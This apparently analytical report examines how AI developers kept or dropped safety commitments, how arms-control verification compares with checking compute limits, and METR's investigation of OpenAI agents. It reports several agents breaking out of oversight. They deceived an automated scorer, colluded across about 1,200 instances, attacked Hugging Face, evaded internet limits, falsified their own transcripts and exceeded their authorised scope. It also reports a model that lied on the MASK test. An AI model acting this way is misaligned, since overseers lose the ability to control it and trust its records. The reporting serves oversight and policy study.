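| October 2024 | To specify safeguards for automated AI research once models could do a wide range of 2–8 hour programming tasks | Thresholds still in preparation |
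| March 2025 | To reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, in place of the 2023 promise | Two higher thresholds |
| May 2025 | To describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it | The same thresholds, with most safeguards left to "a future update" |
| February 2026 | To stop listing specific controls for future levels | Broad recommendations to the industry instead |

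Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still left the higher thresholds undefined a year after the company first promised to define each level in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic added one threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. It dropped the promise because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into such levels.

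Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By then it had kept part of its promise by describing the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but it had not described most of the ASL-4 safeguards. When it introduced the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined".

Anthropic broke its promise if it trained a model past the ASL-3 warning signs before 31 March 2025, because it had not yet published the higher thresholds. If it did so later, it had already withdrawn the promise. The withdrawal came only weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when the promise would have mattered most.

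### xAI's draft and its test for lying

xAI had promised to revise its February 2025 draft within three months but published the new version in August, about three months late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, counts the delay as six months because she measures it from the Seoul deadline. Brittney Gallagher's article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. She describes the February draft as largely placeholders.

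xAI was late but did deliver a fuller framework, while Anthropic delivered part of its promise and withdrew the rest. xAI's delay was also easier to see. Anyone with a calendar could tell that three months had passed, whereas Anthropic had tied its deadline to an event inside the company.

xAI's August version contained an unusually precise threshold. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, since they often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but since she places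 it just below the threshold, it must be the rate of lying.

Gallagher describes two other disputes about whether a company followed its framework. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which was the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. She argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

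Google had promised new tests whenever an update brought a material improvement. That same month, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said it had also run additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model.

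In each case, the company interpreted a rule it had written itself, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. Even xAI's numerical threshold left it unclear which models were covered.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic gave up this general promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, traces the policy's main elements through the 2024 and 2025 versions.

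At the highest capability levels, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers go much further than its own commitments. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of critical development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

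Anthropic now requires itself to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it describes as public but not hard commitments. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

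Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
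- Governments had acted slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic concluded that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

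*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a more detailed account from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect their weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

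The threat of a pause affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. In the earlier model of compliance, a heavier loss makes a promise easier to keep because partners impose the loss after they detect a breach. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own finding would have triggered the pause, so a heavier consequence also gave the company more reason to avoid that finding.

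Karnofsky also offers some evidence that the old policy had an effect. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without something like the ASL-3 requirement. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is well informed, but he worked on the policy, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare with Anthropic. He was also unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort.

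He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Downs and his colleagues would probably compare the change to an orchestra switching to an easier piece. Anthropic may well meet more of its new goals than its old ones, but that alone would not show that it had become safer.

### The case against the rewrite

Many critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. Another believed that people had relied on the promise when choosing careers. Others argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

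Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes and had written publicly about escape clauses. He asked for specific examples of who had promised what and what decisions people had based on those promises. But he agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

Anthropic's own statements support the critics on this point. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The 2023 text allowed amendments, but Anthropic expected most to be incremental. The only reason it gave for loosening the policy substantially was an extreme emergency. A reader could reasonably have concluded that competition alone would not be enough to justify such a change.

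Critics also doubted the company's motives. One commenter complained that others had ignored the money that Anthropic's leaders, including Karnofsky through his wife, stood to make when the company went public. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns.

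Anthropic's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) broke neither an international agreement nor the policy's own rules on amendment. Some laws now require developers to follow published frameworks, but Anthropic meets them through a separate document that Gallagher considers much less substantial. The rewrite is likely to hurt the company's reputation. Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise before keeping it became expensive, so it may find it harder to persuade others that it will keep the next one. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, after four more revisions in less than five months.

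### Promises that depend on rivals

METR foresaw in 2023 that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for that case, which Karnofsky quotes. The later clauses in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) demand less of the developer than METR's.

| Text | When a developer may relax its safeguards or go ahead | What it should do first |
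|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals' work poses unacceptable risks, and other ways to stop it have failed | Tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and check that it adds little risk |
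| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | No set procedure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | In general, unless it has a clear lead or all its leading rivals have strong safeguards | Compare itself with rivals in a Risk Report if their conduct forms part of its case |

Anthropic's change is the most striking because it had rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own, and warned of a "race to the bottom".

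The 2026 policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only while its lead remains significant. A company six months ahead could stop waiting well before six months had passed. Anthropic will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. If there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

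A conditional promise can restrain both sides, as Reagan's pledge on SALT II did for several years. But each superpower could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, while developers know much less about one another's unreleased models and internal security. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If two companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when the other does, a mistaken suspicion could lead both to do so.

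Karnofsky answers that a promise to pause unilaterally was never realistic. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint. If he is right, clauses that depend on what rivals do only make public what companies would have done anyway.

### The July 2026 safety index

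The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public documents and answers to a survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using their own judgement about how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

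| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

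The letters can exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by only 0.02.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what rivals do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Karnofsky rejects that reading of Anthropic's policy. He argues that the company has kept the option of pausing and will have to explain any decision to proceed with a high-risk model.

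The institute is not neutral, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one severe reviewer lowered an average. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and all four finished in the bottom half. They may have missed marks for practices they had but did not disclose, a problem that also affected the scores Wang and colleagues gave for the 2023 commitments.

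Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safe any model is in use.

The finding about weakened pledges is more solid than the grades because anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 texts and see that the company removed its promise to pause, whatever they think of the institute's views. The reviewers also gave Anthropic the highest mark for its framework after the rewrite, so they were not simply punishing it for the change.

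### The pauses of 2026

Soon after the index appeared, several developers held back work, although no outside rule is known to have required them to. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

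| Month | Restraint | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models for release for two weeks, and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | In July its agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | It discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
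| September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training evades limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series, and its chief executive said the reason was safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

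Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused those parts of its internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is roughly how a developer should respond if it accepts the burden of showing that a model is safe.

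Incidents explain the timing of the other pauses better. OpenAI paused training for release after the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it would change its rules as a result, which suggests that the existing framework may not have dealt adequately with such an attack. In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. It still paused some work in August after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the promise was evidently not necessary for a short pause.

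Publicity probably added to the pressure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter private. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the September pause to an agent that got around the company's internet controls on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both explanations involve incidents rather than a model failing a test.

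The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer's internal process can stop a release. OpenAI's own tests revealed the problem, and the report appeared the day before executives signed the White House accord, so the accord had not yet taken effect. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the earlier incidents, and another escape would have harmed the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have released the model without those incidents. Safety frameworks may have helped indirectly, because they led companies to hire staff and run tests that could find such a fault.

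In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. The August pauses hardly contradict him, since they lasted only weeks and he thought the ASL-4 safeguards might require years. The September pause had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That is itself an if-then promise, and OpenAI alone decides when it has met the condition.

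## How the ability to check a commitment changes compliance

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's judgement about when to resume training unless the company gives them access. Governments that try to limit one another's weapons have a similar but more dangerous problem, because inspectors may learn things that would help their own side win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason governments seldom agree to limit arms.

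### The inspection dilemma

Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a government can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access to notice any violation in time to respond. Arms control would also save both sides money. The world's armed forces cost about 2.2 per cent of global output in 2016.

Inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough that the risk of being caught deters cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

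Coe and Vaynman model one country that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In simplified notation, the first country has no reason to cheat secretly if

d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other country detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two countries save by having a deal, and also the most the watching country can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it, k is the cost of the secret work, and d is the discount factor.

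Suppose that d is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.98 and the left-hand side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so τ must be at least 0.43. If satellites and spies would detect half of all attempts, the two countries can make a deal without inspections. If they would detect only a fifth, the deal needs inspectors. But if the country under inspection becomes dangerously exposed once τ passes 0.3, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. (Inspections that alter the military balance also change S and G, so the minimum would move somewhat in the full model.)

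In Coe and Vaynman's model, better observation helps only until it gives the observer a reason to break the deal, whereas in the compliance condition set out earlier it always helped. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could keep adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

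The dilemma is worse for activities that are small, quick, similar to civilian work or located near other secrets. Inspectors would check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. To check a ban on turning existing material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

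### Evidence from arms control

Coe and Vaynman examined three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. One was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

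Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could report it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have monitored them. Allied inspectors had done this in Germany after 1919, so governments knew that inspection could work. Britain refused to be inspected because inspections would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt the British promise to defend it against Germany.

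The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles, which were carried on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. When talks resumed, negotiators settled on continuous inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

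The countries and the missiles were the same in both rounds, so the new inspection method is a plausible cause of the agreement. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also taken power in between and wanted better relations with the West. A government that dislikes a deal can use inspections as an excuse, although the internal documents Coe and Vaynman cite suggest that many officials were genuinely worried.

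Their evidence is mostly about whether governments make agreements, and less about whether they keep them. British naval officials accepted that spies would miss ships slightly over the agreed tonnage, because a large excess would be easy to detect. That was enough for a treaty, but Downs and his colleagues found that several countries built ships over the limit.

### How visible AI promises are

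AI promises vary as much as warships and aircraft did. The grades below are a rough judgement of how well an outsider could establish whether a government or developer had kept its word:

| Promise | Visible without access | What access could add | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | Whether and when it appeared | What the developer left out | High for publication, low for completeness |
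| Limit training compute | Large data centres, power supply, some chip sales | Chip counts and records of training runs | Medium |
| Test models before release | What the developer reports | Test records, interviews, repeated tests | Low, or medium with access |
| Secure model weights | A theft, if someone discloses it | Security controls and trial break-ins | Low, or medium with access |
| Keep humans in command of weapons | Almost nothing | Command records and computer logs | Very low |

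Access is most dangerous for the last two commitments in the table, because it could reveal information that would help a thief or an enemy. A limit on training compute is easier to check because large training runs need a lot of equipment.

### What a compute limit would let inspectors see

Suppose that two governments agree to prohibit training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a developer keeps at 40 per cent of its capacity on average, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The prohibited run would take

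10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. On 25,000 chips, that is about 116 days.

Outsiders' first clue to the training run would be its power use. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 25,000 chips needs 35 megawatts for almost four months. Electricity records and images of cooling equipment could reveal a site of that size, but not whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also reduce the power draw by using fewer chips for longer. With 5,000 chips, the same run would draw 7 megawatts and take about 579 days.

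Chip sales and shipping records would show who had acquired 25,000 advanced chips and perhaps where they were, but not what the owner did with them. On-site inspectors could count the chips and compare their capacity with the owner's records. If confirmed records of ordinary customer work accounted for 2 million of the site's 2.9 million chip-days, 0.9 million would be unexplained. That is enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the site could not have completed the prohibited run by itself in that period, though inspectors would still have to ask about other sites.

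Even with perfect measurement, the limit would not stay useful for long. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start could be matched two years later with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The 25,000 chips could then train that equally capable model in 29 days without breaking the agreement. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect.

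Developers also improve models after the main training run by training them further on the models' own attempts at difficult tasks or by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A developer could stop the main run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spend another 5 × 10²⁵ on further training. If the limit covered only the main run, the developer would have complied while using 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Negotiators could include later training in the limit, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from everyday use of the model, which can run on the same chips.

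### Proposals for checking compute

Inspectors can only examine chips they know about, so Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large untracked stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from the amount of compute at which a violation becomes possible and requires governments to verify everything above it. It covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics chips for later research. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, where the inspection dilemma would arise.

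Export controls already give governments a reason to develop such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes locating a chip by how quickly it responds to trusted servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. The paper also suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. A trial could show that the equipment works, but exporters can impose conditions on buyers more easily than rival powers can on each other.

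*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips to the precursor chemicals monitored by the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons. It also considers having cloud companies report on their customers, as banks do under financial regulation, but warns that this would miss developers that run their own chips.

Under Shavit's method for finding out what a known chip has done, the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a country had declared a million chips and used 25,000 of them for a prohibited run, a random sample of n chips would include at least one of those 25,000 with probability 1 − 0.975ⁿ, which is 92 per cent for 100 chips and more than 99 per cent for 200. Sampling declared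 chips would not detect a run on undeclared ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The records would help inspectors test a developer's account of its work. The method does not cover undeclared clusters, so it would have to be used alongside chip tracking.

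Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that many of the best technical solutions for verification were not yet feasible. They thought physical inspections of data centres could often be used instead if governments had enough political will. But these inspections expose the most information, so the need for political will comes partly from the inspection dilemma.

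Baker and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. They were concerned that researchers had studied many mechanisms without working out how to combine them. Layers can compensate for one another's failures, but a badly chosen combination can create new weaknesses.

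The main components are at different stages:

| Component | Stage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection and chip counts | Possible now, with consent | Sites nobody has declared or found |
| Comparing a buyer's stated use with its business | Relatively established in export control | Misuse by a plausible buyer |
| Locating chips by response time | New to export control, feasible with existing technology | What the chips are doing |
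| Auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide | New to export control, feasible with existing technology | Chips that developers own themselves |
| Recording a cluster's inputs and outputs | Research method | Undeclared clusters |
| Weight snapshots and proof of training | Proposed design | Undeclared chips |

Most of this work concerns the training of models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left detecting prohibited uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could monitor or ban research that would improve advanced models. A compute limit alone does not cover such research. Inspectors could monitor the compute that researchers need to test their ideas, and the few people who can now advance the field. But AI systems may take over more of the research, which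 would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview and more computer activity to interpret.

Inspectors may also have less time to react as chips multiply. If a country's hidden stock grew from 5,000 chips to 10,000, the run in the example above would take 289 days instead of 579, leaving its rival half as long to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In the simulation, an agreement lasts until month 25.5 if the parties also verify matching safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These results depend on assumptions about technologies that hardly anyone has tested. Gan also treats the cost of monitoring as a serious obstacle, whereas Coe and Vaynman regard inspection budgets as small compared with the cost of an arms race.

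### Self-reports and tests arranged by developers

Outsiders cannot use chip counts to check whether a developer has kept a promise to test or supervise its models. Most of the evidence comes from the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026), the organisation that first proposed responsible scaling policies, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger from automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing.

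METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR received some of this evidence, and for an earlier review it also had access to unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A self-report is therefore more useful if an independent reader can examine the material behind it. The public still has to trust that reader, and in this case METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private.

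Developers also arrange for outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and find blind spots. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR disclosed at the start of its June 2026 account of the evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account. A tester can learn a great deal about a model under such terms, but readers cannot tell what the company would have blocked from publication.

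### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders had deeper access in the investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

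OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another while they attempted hacking exercises. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible exercises and were looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not have reconstructed any of this.

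The amount of data mattered as much as the visit. During its first two periods on site, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then substantially revised its report. To check how complete the new data were, it took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board.

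METR was less certain about the reliability of the records. Agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them apparently small experiments. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

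The two organisations had agreed on seven questions in advance. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. The August investigation could therefore establish much of what had happened without showing whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine root causes and planned remedies.

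OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators after an incident, affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

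### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. A tester had already spent three weeks inside Anthropic earlier that year for a METR report, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The new evaluators were to stay longer and see more than that tester had.

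The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. The dispute is a commercial version of the inspection dilemma, because the details that show whether a model is dangerous may also help a competitor build it.

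The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October specifies in advance what must stay confidential. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. However, Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspections.

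METR is the only evaluator at this level. Anthropic still approves the reports of evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a company owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

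OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of risk staff | Selected models, data, records and staff for each study |
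| Subject | The company's models, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions about models, tests and monitoring |
| Publication | No veto, redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information, with some results kept internal |

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, six people will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

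To judge compliance, an evaluator would have to examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and none of the four studies covers this. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. He finds this claim plausible, and the accord's audit clause is loose enough to allow it.

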